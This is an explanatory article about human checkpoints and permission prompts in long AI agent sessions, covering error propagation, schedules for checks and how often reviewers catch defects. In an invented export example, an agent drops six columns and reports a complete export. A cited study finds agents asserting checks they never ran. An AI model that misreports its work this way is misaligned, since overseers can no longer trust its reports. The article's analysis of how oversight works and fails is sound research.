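# Human checkpoints and forced confirmation points in long agent sessions: where they help and what they cost

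## How a long agent session goes off course, and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads a task, picks an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result and picks the next action. An agent session is one continuous stretch of this work on a user's task, and some last for hours. A human checkpoint is a planned stop at which a person inspects the agent's work before the agent continues. (In programming, "checkpoint" can also mean a saved copy of a program's state.)

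An agent can adopt a wrong assumption in the first minutes of a session and build everything else on it. One remedy is a scheduled stop at which a person audits the agent's assumptions. Another is a prompt that asks the user whether a claim that came up during the session should count as a requirement. Nobody appears to have measured either remedy directly in long real sessions. Researchers have measured related problems (wrong steps, dangerous commands, hidden defects, missing information), but applying those findings to checkpoints takes some care.

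### The agent's own text comes back as input

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next. At each step, the software around it, called the harness, builds a new input from the user's request, the tool descriptions and the record of the session so far, including the model's own remarks. A sentence the model wrote at step 7 is therefore part of its input at step 8, and may still be there at step 40.

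*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives a small example of a model repeating its own earlier mistake. The model wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* as novels with child narrators, and one turn later it copied the list into the methodology section of an abstract. When the researchers left the model's earlier replies out of its input, the abstract did not include the wrong examples.

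The record of a long session outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the harness replaces older parts with a summary, usually one the model writes. Some agents can also keep notes. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a note tool that lets an agent record, for example, a spreadsheet total before it switches to a text document. The harness stores these notes separately from the summary and can show them again at later decisions. The agent can replace an outdated note with a newer one, but only if something leads it to doubt the old one.

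An error in an agent's notes or summaries can persist through later ones. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, put chains of eight agents into small game worlds with hidden rules, where each agent left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. Because the rules formed a known list, a separate model could grade every note fact by fact. When a note stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the error in 60% of cases and corrected it in 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 49% and 20% for GPT-6 Astra. Wrong statements were rare (6% of the facts in late notes for Sol and 4% for Astra) and the worlds were toys, so the results are evidence of how persistent a written error is, not of how often errors get written down. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports something similar from a very long run of a coding agent, in which successive summaries carried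 forward a false picture of the task. It explains that summaries "consolidate the model's current beliefs; they do not validate them."

### An invented example: the customer export

In a made-up case, a user asks an agent to export all customer records to a CSV file for a new billing system. At step 4, the agent finds 48,000 customers and 31 columns in the database. At step 6, it finds an old script that e-mailed monthly reports as attachments. It concludes that the export will also be e-mailed and guesses that the mail server rejects anything above 10 MB. At step 7, it writes in its notes: "Export must stay under 10 MB." At step 22, the harness condenses the session record into a summary that lists two constraints, CSV format and a size below 10 MB. At step 30, the first full export comes to 14 MB. The agent drops six columns, including tax numbers and delivery addresses, which reduces the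 file to 9.1 MB. At step 34, it reports that it has exported all 48,000 records within the size limit.

Nothing crashed, the file opens, and it includes every customer. This is a silent defect, an error in work that runs and looks correct.

The agent's premises, meaning the claims it relied on along the way, came from different sources. The user said they wanted all customer records as CSV. The agent observed the 31 columns and the 14 MB. It inferred that the file would be sent by e-mail, and from that it inferred the 10 MB limit, but it checked neither inference.

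A requirement is a condition that the result must meet because the user wants it, and where a claim came from does not settle whether it is a requirement. Tax numbers are quite likely a requirement for a billing export, though the user never mentioned them. A 10 MB limit on the mail server, even if it exists, is not a requirement if the user means to upload the file. The mistake at step 7 was writing "must" in the note, which presented a guess about e-mail as a condition on the result and left no record of the guess. By step 22 the limit appears next to the CSV format, which the user did ask for, and looks like another of the user's requirements.

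*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists this mistake as "spurious constraint inference" in its taxonomy of agent failures. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) is motivated by a broader worry, which is not one of its results, that a model unable to tell its own output from the user's words will treat its own mistakes as facts the user supplied. As a defence, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record their evidence, recommends that stored memory keep raw observations, extracted facts and inferences apart, each with its source. The note at step 7 would then have read something like "guess, based on old mail script: attachments may be limited to 10 MB", and there would have been something to check at step 30.

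### Where errors enter, and how they spread

The export agent went wrong about a fifth of the way through its session, which seems typical. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure. In the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of failures, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom followed after a median of another 67% of the run. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first thing to go wrong was what the paper calls task and knowledge state, such as a plan, a fact sheet, or a belief about what a web page showed. Across all the earliest errors, 42% were wrong decisions made despite adequate information, and another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent asserted a fact it had never observed or a check it had never performed.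 The 10 MB limit was probably a fabrication.

The record usually contained evidence of the error before the run failed. This was true in 68 runs, but agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of them. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs. Some response followed in 34, mostly a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the wrong state. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but relied on the same wrong assumption. Similarly, if a person stops the export agent and tells it to try again, it will produce another small file unless the note is also removed.

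Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and no human checked a sample of its labels. Wang and colleagues compared the error origins with the decisive steps that human annotators had marked in Who&When, and 59% fell within one step. Two thirds of the Who&When runs were short, with a median of about nine steps, so the proportions probably carry over to long sessions better than the step counts do. No people took part in any of the runs, so the study addresses how errors spread, and only indirectly whether a human stop would catch them.

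*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study in which human annotators settled the labels, examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on command-line tasks. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The point after which the agent never recovered came around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. The largest cause, at 30.7%, was false premises, meaning unverified assumptions about the task or its environment. The models date from 2025, so the step numbers may be different for newer models.

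Those medians overstate how long a person has to step in. Measured within each run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, though 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten. However, "no recovery" here means only that the agent did not recover on its own. A person who knows that the file can't be sent by e-mail could still rescue the export at step 33.

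Agents are also more likely to make a mistake right after making one. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs and found that in software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference may arise because hard tasks produce more wrong steps throughout, a point Wang and colleagues make about such data generally. In 84.1% of the failed runs in these two domains, the last step looked correct on its own.

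"Spread" covers several different things, and Wang and colleagues separate them in a way that fits the export example:

- A one-off error does not spread. The agent mistypes a file name at step 12, gets an error message and fixes it.
- Contamination means that the agent keeps a wrong state and reuses it, as with the note that survives into the summary. It occurred in 74 of the 95 runs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls a similar pattern history error accumulation and notes that the output can be consistent with itself and still wrong.
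- A cascade is one error that influences several later events (23 runs). If the 10 MB note also led the agent to write a size test and rewrite the documentation, that would be one.
- Drift is a growing distance between what the agent is working towards and what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues count divergence from any explicit reference, such as a goal, plan or policy, and found it in 36 runs. The export agent ends up working towards a small file when the user wanted a complete one.

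These can overlap, but each can also happen without the others. An agent with the wrong database password in its notes may issue twenty failing commands, which is a cascade, while still pursuing the right goal. Drift can also result from many small reinterpretations, with no single one responsible. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, which is a problem for any scheme meant to stop the agent at the moment it goes wrong.

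*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" more narrowly, to mean that an agent exceeds the data, tools, scope or time that its task permits, for instance by searching a manager's mailbox to improve a routine e-mail. The export agent did not drift in this sense, because it had permission for every step it took.

Wang and colleagues offer a simple model of why recovery matters, in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability *q*, while a contaminated run returns to clean with probability *r* or fails with probability *b*. In these terms, a human checkpoint is an attempt to raise *r*. In an illustrative case with *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, about 10% of runs have avoided permanent failure after 100 steps if *r* is zero, and about 60% if *r* is 0.25.

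### Where a person can step in

There are five natural places for a stop, and they open on quite different parts of the export session.

| Stop | Place in the example | What a person can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval: the user accepts, changes or rejects a plan before the agent carries it out | Before step 4 | A misunderstanding of the format, the source or the purpose | The 10 MB limit, which the agent has not yet invented |
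| Permission prompt: the user allows or refuses one action | Steps 30 to 33, when the agent runs the export command | A dangerous command; on close reading, a short column list | The reason for the short list, since the command itself is harmless |
| Scheduled checkpoint: a person inspects the work at a planned interval | Step 15, say | The note about 10 MB, if the person looks at premises | Everything, if the person looks only at output, which has no defect yet |
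| Requirement confirmation: the agent asks whether a new claim is a requirement | Step 7 | That the user never wanted a size limit | Inferences that the agent does not recognise as new conditions |
| Final review: a person inspects the finished result | After step 34 | The missing columns, if the person compares the file with the database | The source of the mistake, unless the notes are part of the review |

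The table slightly oversimplifies plan approval. If the agent explores the project before it plans, the plan may already include the size limit, and removing it takes the least work at that point. Requirement confirmation can also fail. A user who half-remembers something about attachments may answer "yes, 10 MB sounds right", which gives the guess the user's authority and is worse than if the agent had never asked.

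How well a scheduled checkpoint works depends heavily on what the person sees. A premise audit, which checks what the agent believes rather than what it has done or produced, would find the note at step 15, but an inspection of the output would not. Zhao and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the inspector, reading the first part of a run and judging whether it was already past recovery. The model recognised 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name and 28.8% when given its core requirements. For failures that began with a false premise, the share rose from 15% to 32%. People may do better or worse, but they too would need to see the word "all" in the requirements to recognise that dropping six columns was a mistake.

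Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have addressed each of their 95 failures. Human review could have addressed 31, but it was never the most direct remedy. A written task contract, fixed at the start, could have addressed 64. In 20 runs, the most direct remedy was a record of where each stored fact came from. These are judgements about finished runs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. They still suggest that stopping for human review works better when the agent has kept a record that a person can audit.

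### Catch rates, approval rates and what they cost

Four quantities describe how well a stop works. The catch rate is the share of errors present at a check that the person notices and stops. The approval rate is the share of prompts that users approve. A false alarm is a refusal or interruption when nothing was wrong. The fourth quantity is the time the stop takes from the person, which can also include the time the agent spends waiting.

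Suppose an agent issues 200 permission prompts, 6 of which should be refused. A careful user spends 20 seconds on each prompt, refuses 5 of the 6, and mistakenly refuses 3 harmless ones. The user therefore catches 83% of the prompts that should be refused and wrongly refuses about 1.5% of the 194 harmless ones. Reviewing all 200 takes about 67 minutes, or roughly 13 minutes per caught error. The user approves 192 prompts, or 96%.

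Suppose a second user spends two seconds on each prompt and refuses 8 at random. That takes under seven minutes, and the approval rate is again 96%, but the expected catch rate is 4%. A flawless user would approve 97%, so a high approval rate alone does not prove inattention; most of the prompts may have been harmless. The same caution applies to the approval rates that researchers have measured for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, because a log of clicks does not record which prompts deserved a refusal.

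## When to check: an experiment with scheduled confirmations

Checking an agent after every step wastes time when most steps are right, and checking only at the end means redoing a lot of work when an early step was wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out how to schedule checks so that a task takes the least time on average, then tried the schedules on 48 people. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing scheduled human checkpoints directly. However, the participants were looking for wrong steps, such as a missing item in a shopping cart, rather than wrong premises.

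### How eight people looked for an agent's mistakes

The work began with eight people who each spent 45 minutes supervising commercial agents on five tasks. Manus planned a trip and filled a cart with pizza ingredients, ChatGPT Agent edited an image and copied invoices into a spreadsheet, and Browser Use played Overcooked, a cooking video game. Participants checked every step of their first task and only the end result of the other four.

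Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Some agents let a user take over at any moment, but six participants said this still left them unsure when to look. A typical error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one trip, the activity list showed a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th.

Most people checked for and fixed errors in the same order. They first compared the final screenshot with what they wanted (confirmation). If something was wrong, they skimmed the whole history and then went through it step by step from the beginning until they found the mistake (diagnosis). They then told the agent how to fix it (correction) and waited while it repeated everything from that step on (redo).

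All 40 trials included a confirmation; 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction. In two hotel-booking trials, participants missed an error, partly because it was unclear what counted as one. A slightly more expensive hotel near public transport, for example, may be a fine choice. In three Overcooked trials, participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake. The agent had continued after making it, and they had expected the agent to correct itself. Two participants with document tasks downloaded the file and fixed it by hand.

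Zhou and colleagues therefore restrict their model to tasks with a clear right answer and to users who need to read the history from the start. They also assume that an error spoils the steps after it, and that if a user approves a step, all earlier steps are correct.

### The expected time of a schedule

Take a task of $N$ steps. The user has verified everything up to step $i$, and the next check comes after step $j$. With slightly shorter notation than in the paper, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

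$$T[i,j] = c_j + P_{ij}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_{im}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + V(m-1)\right)$$

where

- $c_j$ is the time the user takes to confirm the state after step $j$;
- $P_{ij}$ is the probability that all the steps from $i+1$ to $j$ are correct, which is the product of their accuracies, $p_{i+1} \cdots p_j$;
- $F_{im}$ is the probability that step $m$ is the first wrong one, $p_{i+1} \cdots p_{m-1}(1-p_m)$;
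- $d_k$ is the time the user takes to inspect step $k$ during diagnosis, $f_m$ the time to explain what was wrong with step $m$, and $r_k$ the time the agent takes to redo step $k$;
- $V(j)$ is the expected time remaining after step $j$ with the best placement of all later checks, so it is the smallest of the values $T[j,j+1]$ to $T[j,N]$, and $V(N)=0$.

The check itself always adds $c_j$ to the total. If every step was right, the task continues from step $j$. If step $m$ was the first wrong one, the user inspects each step up to $m$ and explains the problem, and the agent redoes steps $m$ to $j$. The task then continues with only the steps before $m$ verified. The redone step has the same chance of failing as before, which seems pessimistic because the user has just explained the fix.

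The task always ends with a check, so the algorithm starts there and works backwards. When one step remains, the check can only go after that step, which gives $V(N-1)$. When two steps remain, the algorithm compares the two possible positions for the next check and keeps the quicker one. It repeats this comparison for each earlier step until it reaches the start. If the first unverified step is wrong, the task returns to where it was, so the same unknown appears on both sides of the equation and the algorithm has to solve for it.

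Correction time cancels out when schedules are compared, because the user has to explain each mistake wherever the checks are. The equation omits the agent's first pass through the steps because that pass takes the same time under any schedule.

**Two steps by hand.** Let every time be 1, leave out correction time as Zhou and colleagues do, and let each step be right with probability 0.8. Suppose that the first step is already verified and only the second is left. The check costs 1. With probability 0.2 the step is wrong, which costs 1 for inspecting it and 1 for redoing it, and the user is then back in the same position:

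$$V(1) = 1 + 0.2\,(2 + V(1)), \quad \text{so} \quad V(1) = 1.75$$

Now take the whole task with a single check at the end. With probability 0.64 both steps are right and the task is finished. With probability 0.2 the first step is wrong, so the user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and everything starts again. With probability 0.16 only the second step is wrong, so the user inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and 1.75 units remain:

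$$T = 1 + 0.2\,(3 + T) + 0.16\,(3 + 1.75), \quad \text{so} \quad T = 2.95$$

With a check after each step, the first check costs 1. With probability 0.8 the first step is right and 1.75 units remain, and with probability 0.2 the user inspects it, the agent redoes it, and the task starts again:

$$T = 1 + 0.8 \times 1.75 + 0.2\,(2 + T), \quad \text{so} \quad T = 3.5$$

The single check is quicker. At an accuracy of 0.5, however, the plan with one check takes 8.5 units and the plan with two takes 8.0, so the extra check saves time. The two plans tie at an accuracy of about 0.618.

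The two-step example favors checking at the end because there is very little to redo. The same equation gives a different result for a 16-step image-editing task with the times from Zhou and colleagues' simulations (10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one). The table shows the expected seconds spent confirming, diagnosing and redoing, calculated from the equation for evenly spaced checks.

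| Schedule | 91% accuracy per step | 99% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 187 | 29 |
| Every 8 steps | 124 | 31 |
| Every 4 steps | 106 | 47 |
| Every step | 196 | 164 |

At 91% accuracy, checking every four steps takes a little over half as long as either extreme. At 99%, no schedule in the table is faster than a single check at the end. The paper's own test of this kind shows the same pattern. Its optimal schedule has a check at almost every step when accuracy is 70% or lower, quickly drops to fewer checks above 80%, and has only the final check at 99%.

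The optimal schedule can be uneven. It puts more checks in the middle of the task when four steps there have an accuracy of only 0.75, and it spaces checks further apart towards the end when confirmation gets slower as the task goes on.

### The study with 48 people

For the main study, Zhou and colleagues replaced the real agents with a simulated one, a web page that stepped through prepared screenshots and showed a waiting screen in between. This kept the agent's speed and mistakes the same for every participant. The three tasks were shopping (8 steps, with an assumed accuracy of 87.5% per step), image editing (12 steps, 91%) and Overcooked (16 steps, 93%). The mistakes copied real failures from earlier runs. The shopping agent, for instance, failed to replace an item that was out of stock, and the Overcooked agent fetched a tomato instead of an onion.

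Each participant did every task twice, once with the model's schedule of checks and once with a check only at the end. The two versions differed in content but had the error in the same position, and their order varied between participants. A seventh trial contained no error, so that participants would not expect one every time.

| | Check at the end | Scheduled checks | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
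| All tasks | 264.70 s | 228.86 s | 13.54% |
| Shopping | about 273 s | 225.33 s | 17.44% |
| Image editing | about 233 s | 215.85 s | 7.46% |
| Overcooked | about 314 s | 264.51 s | 15.64% |

Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred checking at the end and 2 had no preference. Diagnosing errors took a small part of the time, but participants disliked doing it when the history was long. One who could check only at the end complained, "I don't know which step to check." Most participants (77%) disagreed that the checks had disrupted their flow, although they had nothing else to do while they waited.

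The time saved depended heavily on where the error was. Scheduled checks saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. They made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late, because the user had already spent time on checks that found nothing and there was little left to redo. The overall saving of 13.54% is an average over the mix of error positions that the experimenters chose.

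The agent's own execution made up 78% of the average trial, confirmation 13% and diagnosis 9%. Scheduled checks cut diagnosis time by 17% and redo time by 22%, but confirmation took longer. If the 22% refers to all execution time, which makes the totals roughly add up, the agent worked about 48 seconds less, diagnosis took about 4 seconds less, and confirmation took about 16 seconds more. On that estimate, participants had to give the task about 12 more seconds of attention but got the result about 36 seconds sooner.

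That is a good trade for someone watching the screen but a bad one for someone who would otherwise be doing something else, even without counting the time it takes to get back into interrupted work.

If real errors tend to come early, the 29% is the more relevant figure, and there is decent evidence that many do. Wang and colleagues found that the median error came 18% of the way through a run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, found that the decisive errors of Magentic-One and SWE-Agent clustered in the early steps, often in the initial plan. In Captain-Agent, which assembles its teams of agents automatically, the decisive errors were spread through the run.

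Early errors are also hard to find. In the same benchmark, automatic methods identified the decisive step of a Magentic-One run 52% of the time when that step came in the last third of the run and 8% when it came in the first third. These results are for programs, but a person reading the same log faces a similar problem.

A different kind of experiment also favours stopping early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task and gave it back to the agent at a fixed point in the run. On a set of short tool-using tasks, they measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the missing piece was the goal, the rate was 0.78 if the agent got it back after 10% of the run, 0.50 after 30%, 0.39 after 70% and 0.40 if it never did. When it was an input, such as which data source to use, the rate started at 0.46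 and was still 0.36 at the halfway point, slightly above the 0.33 without help.

So a check on the agent's understanding of the goal should come very early, and a check on its data can wait a while. But the agents in this experiment received correct information automatically, whereas at a real checkpoint someone would first have to notice that it was missing.

### Where the assumptions are weak

The model assumes that a user who looks at a wrong state sees that it is wrong, and that a user who looks for the first mistake finds it. The eight-person study found exceptions to both, and later studies in which people inspected agents' work had worse results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), for example, tested an interface that helped people find errors faster and feel more confident but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

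Missing an error at a scheduled check wastes the check and also makes the error harder to find later, because the user then assumes everything before the approved step is correct. In the hypothetical export from the previous section, the agent writes down a false 10 MB limit at step 7. A user who approves the work at step 15 and later finds columns missing would start looking at step 16 and never reach the cause. With a single check at the end, the user at least reads the whole history.

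Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, provide a formula for unreliable checks, which they derived for automatic ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a step is wrong, $a$ the chance that the check accepts a wrong step and $b$ the chance that it rejects a right one. If the agent retries until the check accepts, the chance that an accepted step is wrong is

$$q = \frac{\varepsilon a}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-b) + \varepsilon a}$$

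They measured $\varepsilon = 0.049$ for GPT-6 Astra on a chain of 16 arithmetic steps. With no checks, about 55% of such chains would contain an error. Suppose that a check after every step misses 40% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct steps (both numbers are made up). Then $q$ is about 0.021, and 29% of the chains would still contain an error. The checks nearly halve the share of faulty chains in this example, but calling the remaining chains "verified" would overstate their reliability.

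Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the comparison between the two schedules appears to come entirely from those six. The accuracies in the model imply an error in only about two thirds of runs (66% for shopping, 68% for image editing and 69% for Overcooked). In a run without errors, intermediate checks take time without catching anything.

If the extra confirmations add roughly 16 seconds to a run without errors and save 36 seconds in a run with one, the study's schedule would lose time overall once fewer than about 31% of runs contained an error. An optimal schedule would have fewer checks at that error rate, so the limit applies to this particular schedule rather than to the method. The number of errors may also have influenced participants' preference for intermediate checks, since people who had just supervised an agent that kept making mistakes had good reason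 to want more control.

**The tasks took about four minutes.** Participants could keep the whole task in their heads, and all of them were present throughout. Zhou and colleagues describe long agent tasks as taking 10 to 30 minutes, and some sessions last for hours. A longer session leaves more to redo after an early error, which favours checking, but the user also has to recall more at each check. We can't tell from this study which effect is larger.

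The errors in the experiment were also visible in a screenshot as soon as they happened. Wang and colleagues found evidence against the original error in 68 failed runs, but only 32 of those runs already contained the evidence when the error occurred. In the other 36 the evidence appeared later, so a person who checked immediately would have had to rely on their own knowledge of the task.

The study compared the model's schedule only with a check at the end, and nobody checked every step. The result therefore shows that some intermediate checks were better than none, but not that this schedule was better than a simpler one, such as a check every four steps.

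The paper fills part of this gap with simulations. In one set, every step had a fixed probability of becoming a checkpoint, and the researchers varied that probability to produce schedules ranging from about one check to a check at every step, with 5,000 simulated runs for each. Average completion time was U-shaped in all three tasks, and the model's schedule was at or slightly below the bottom of the curve. This was almost inevitable because the simulated runs followed the same assumptions that the model optimises for. The more useful result is that the best random schedules came close to the model's with about as many checks, so the number of checks seems to matter much more than their exact positions.

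In the model, each step is equally risky, and nothing after a wrong step can be right until the user intervenes. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the second assumption on coding tasks. The researchers took 47 failed runs, restarted the agent many times from different points in each, and counted how often it went on to succeed. AI judges had also marked what they considered the first mistake in each run. At 64 of the 95 marked steps tested, the agent's chance of success did not fall. In some cases the run was already lost by then, and in others the agent could still recover as easily as before.

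A human annotator did only somewhat better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. This also undermines the diagnosis stage, because if the user marks the wrong step, the agent redoes the task from a point that may already contain the real error.

Returning the agent to the right step may not be enough to fix a run. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of 95 runs. In 56, they judged that the agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop.

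The study also used the same accuracy for every step of a task, although its model allows accuracy to vary by step. *seqBench* (2025), a benchmark of sequential reasoning puzzles, found that a language model was more likely to go wrong at, say, step 5 when the problem had 80 steps than when it had 20. If agents behave the same way, accuracy measured on short tasks will overestimate accuracy on long ones, and the schedule will have too few early checks.

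### A break-even rule

Few users will have accuracies and timings for every step. The following rule is the author's own simplification, and nobody has tested it. A check pays when

**(chance of an error) × (catch rate) × (time saved by catching it now) > (time the check takes)**

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent has made an error since the last check, that catching it now rather than at the end would save 300 seconds, and that the check takes 20 seconds. The check then saves time on average if the reviewer catches more than 20 / (0.3 × 300), or about 22%, of errors. A fairly careless reviewer could do that, at least for visible errors. If catching the error saved only 60 seconds, the check would lose time on average even if the reviewer caught every error.

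In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues use the same basic comparison to decide when an agent should ask a question, weighing the expected gain from an answer against the mental effort for the user.

Each term in the rule is easy to get wrong:

- The chance of an error should include only errors that would affect the result, and not slips that the agent fixes by itself.
- The catch rate is for the kind of error in question. A reviewer who catches most wrong dates in a screenshot may catch almost none of the false assumptions in an agent's notes.
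- The time saved is usually less than the work done since the error. *RippleCP* (2026) measured this for saved copies of a coding agent's state. The first saved copy protected 156.5 seconds of work and saved 100 seconds after a failure. A second one protected another 41.8 seconds and saved nothing. These were not human checks, but the same discount probably applies to them.
- The time the check takes should include getting back into whatever the user was doing before. If a check takes 20 seconds and the interruption costs another 60, the necessary catch rate in the example goes from 0.22 to 0.89.

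False alarms also take time. If the reviewer stops a sound run 5% of the time and each false alarm wastes 100 seconds, the average check takes 3.5 seconds longer and the necessary catch rate becomes 0.26.

The rule also leaves out harm that can't be measured in minutes. A person should check any action that could delete a database or send an e-mail to the wrong person, even if errors are very rare. Zhou and colleagues suggest making checks mandatory for such actions, whatever the estimated accuracy.

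It also assumes one user and one agent. When several agents share a person, a check on one delays the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled this situation in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, with agents that can search for missing information, ask the person for it, or carry on with other work. They proved that no rule that evaluates each agent separately is optimal, because the cost of a question depends on which other agents are waiting. Their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, reduced total cost by 18% to 31% on average compared with three simpler rules. It too assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

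**What happens as agents improve.** The 48-person study took its accuracies from trial runs of agents available in 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes per step. The table applies the break-even rule to a 20-second check after ten steps.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of an error in ten steps | Catch rate needed if catching it saves 5 minutes | Catch rate needed if catching it saves 1 hour |
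|---|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 9.6% | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 99.5% | 4.9% | Never pays | 0.11 |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | Never pays | 0.56 |

For short tasks, a modest improvement in the agent is enough to make intermediate checks pointless. The third row may be close to what current models achieve on well-defined work. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, GPT-6 Astra answered each chain of 16 linked mathematics problems in one go and got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains, or about 99.4% accuracy per problem. But those were exam-style problems with definite answers, and an agent guessing at what a user wants may do much worse.

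Long sessions, however, increase the need for checks. At 99.5% accuracy per step, the chance of at least one error is 4.9% over 10 steps and 39% over 100, and an error in a session of several hours can easily waste an hour. Greater accuracy therefore mainly affects how far apart the checks should be.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* gives a formula for how far apart to place checks. It assumes that the checks are perfect and that, when a check finds an error, the agent redoes every step since the previous check. If a check takes as much work as $c$ steps and each step fails with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the best interval is roughly $\sqrt{c/\varepsilon}$ steps. With $c = 4$, the exact version gives a check every 7 steps at an error rate of 4.9%, every 18 steps at 1% and every 61 steps at 0.1%. Experiments with GPT-6 Astra and a programmed checker matched the predictions at all three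 values of $c$ tested.

Because of the square root, an agent that makes a hundred times fewer errors needs checks only about ten times less often. Each check then covers ten times as many steps and is much less likely to find anything. A person who has to inspect 61 steps, and found nothing wrong in the last fifteen checks, will probably read less carefully than the participants in a four-minute study. The formula's assumption that checks are perfect therefore becomes less realistic as each check covers more work.

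## What people catch when they inspect an agent's work

A scheduled check saves time only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people caught defects in an agent's code when the code passed its tests. The 36 participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%) and were usually confident about the ones they missed.

### Six tasks with planted defects

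The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they stopped checking once the tool was clearly doing a good job. Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

For the main experiment they recruited 44 people who knew basic Python. Six took part in a pilot and two had incomplete sessions, which left 36. Of these, 6 rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced.

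Each task asked for one short function, such as one that adds up a member's charges. A coding agent wrote the function directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent, and reopen the written requirements at any time. Before handing over the work, they had to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

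The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The code in the remaining two had a silent defect, so it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. In a scheduling task, for example, the code merged two classes if one began at the exact minute the other ended. In a waiting-list task, it kept the first request listed for each member instead of the earliest one.

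Participants did three tasks, one of each kind, saw how their solutions had done, and then did three more. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The second round has one fewer case because one participant did nothing in the final task.

The rate ranged across tasks from 1 in 12 for the merged classes to 9 in 12 for an error with refunds, so the 39% average depends as much on these six defects as on the people. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

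### Why the ordinary test passes

The refund task shows what a useful check has to do. The function had to total each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it. With some invented amounts, the results look like this:

| Input | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charges of 40 and 25 | 65 | 65 |
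| An approved charge of 40 and a cancelled charge of 25 | 40 | 40 |
| An approved charge of 40 and a refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |

The first test is generic. The second is better chosen because it tries one of the special cases in the requirements, but it still can't expose the defect. Only the third depends on the mistaken premise that a refund leaves the total unchanged. Asking the agent to "check the code" may not help either, because an agent that has misread the rule can easily repeat the misreading when it checks.

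The value of a passed test can be put in numbers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the code mishandles refunds, and let $a$ be the chance that faulty code passes the test anyway. If correct code always passes, the chance that the code is wrong after a pass is

$$\frac{0.3\,a}{0.3\,a + 0.7}$$

For the first two tests, $a$ is 1 and the remaining chance of this defect is still 30%. The user has done some work but learned nothing about refunds. For the third test, $a$ is 0 and the remaining chance is also 0.

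### Where the inspections failed

Dissanayake and colleagues combined the logs with participants' messages to the agent and the tests they wrote, and traced how far each inspection got.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Total (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
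| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

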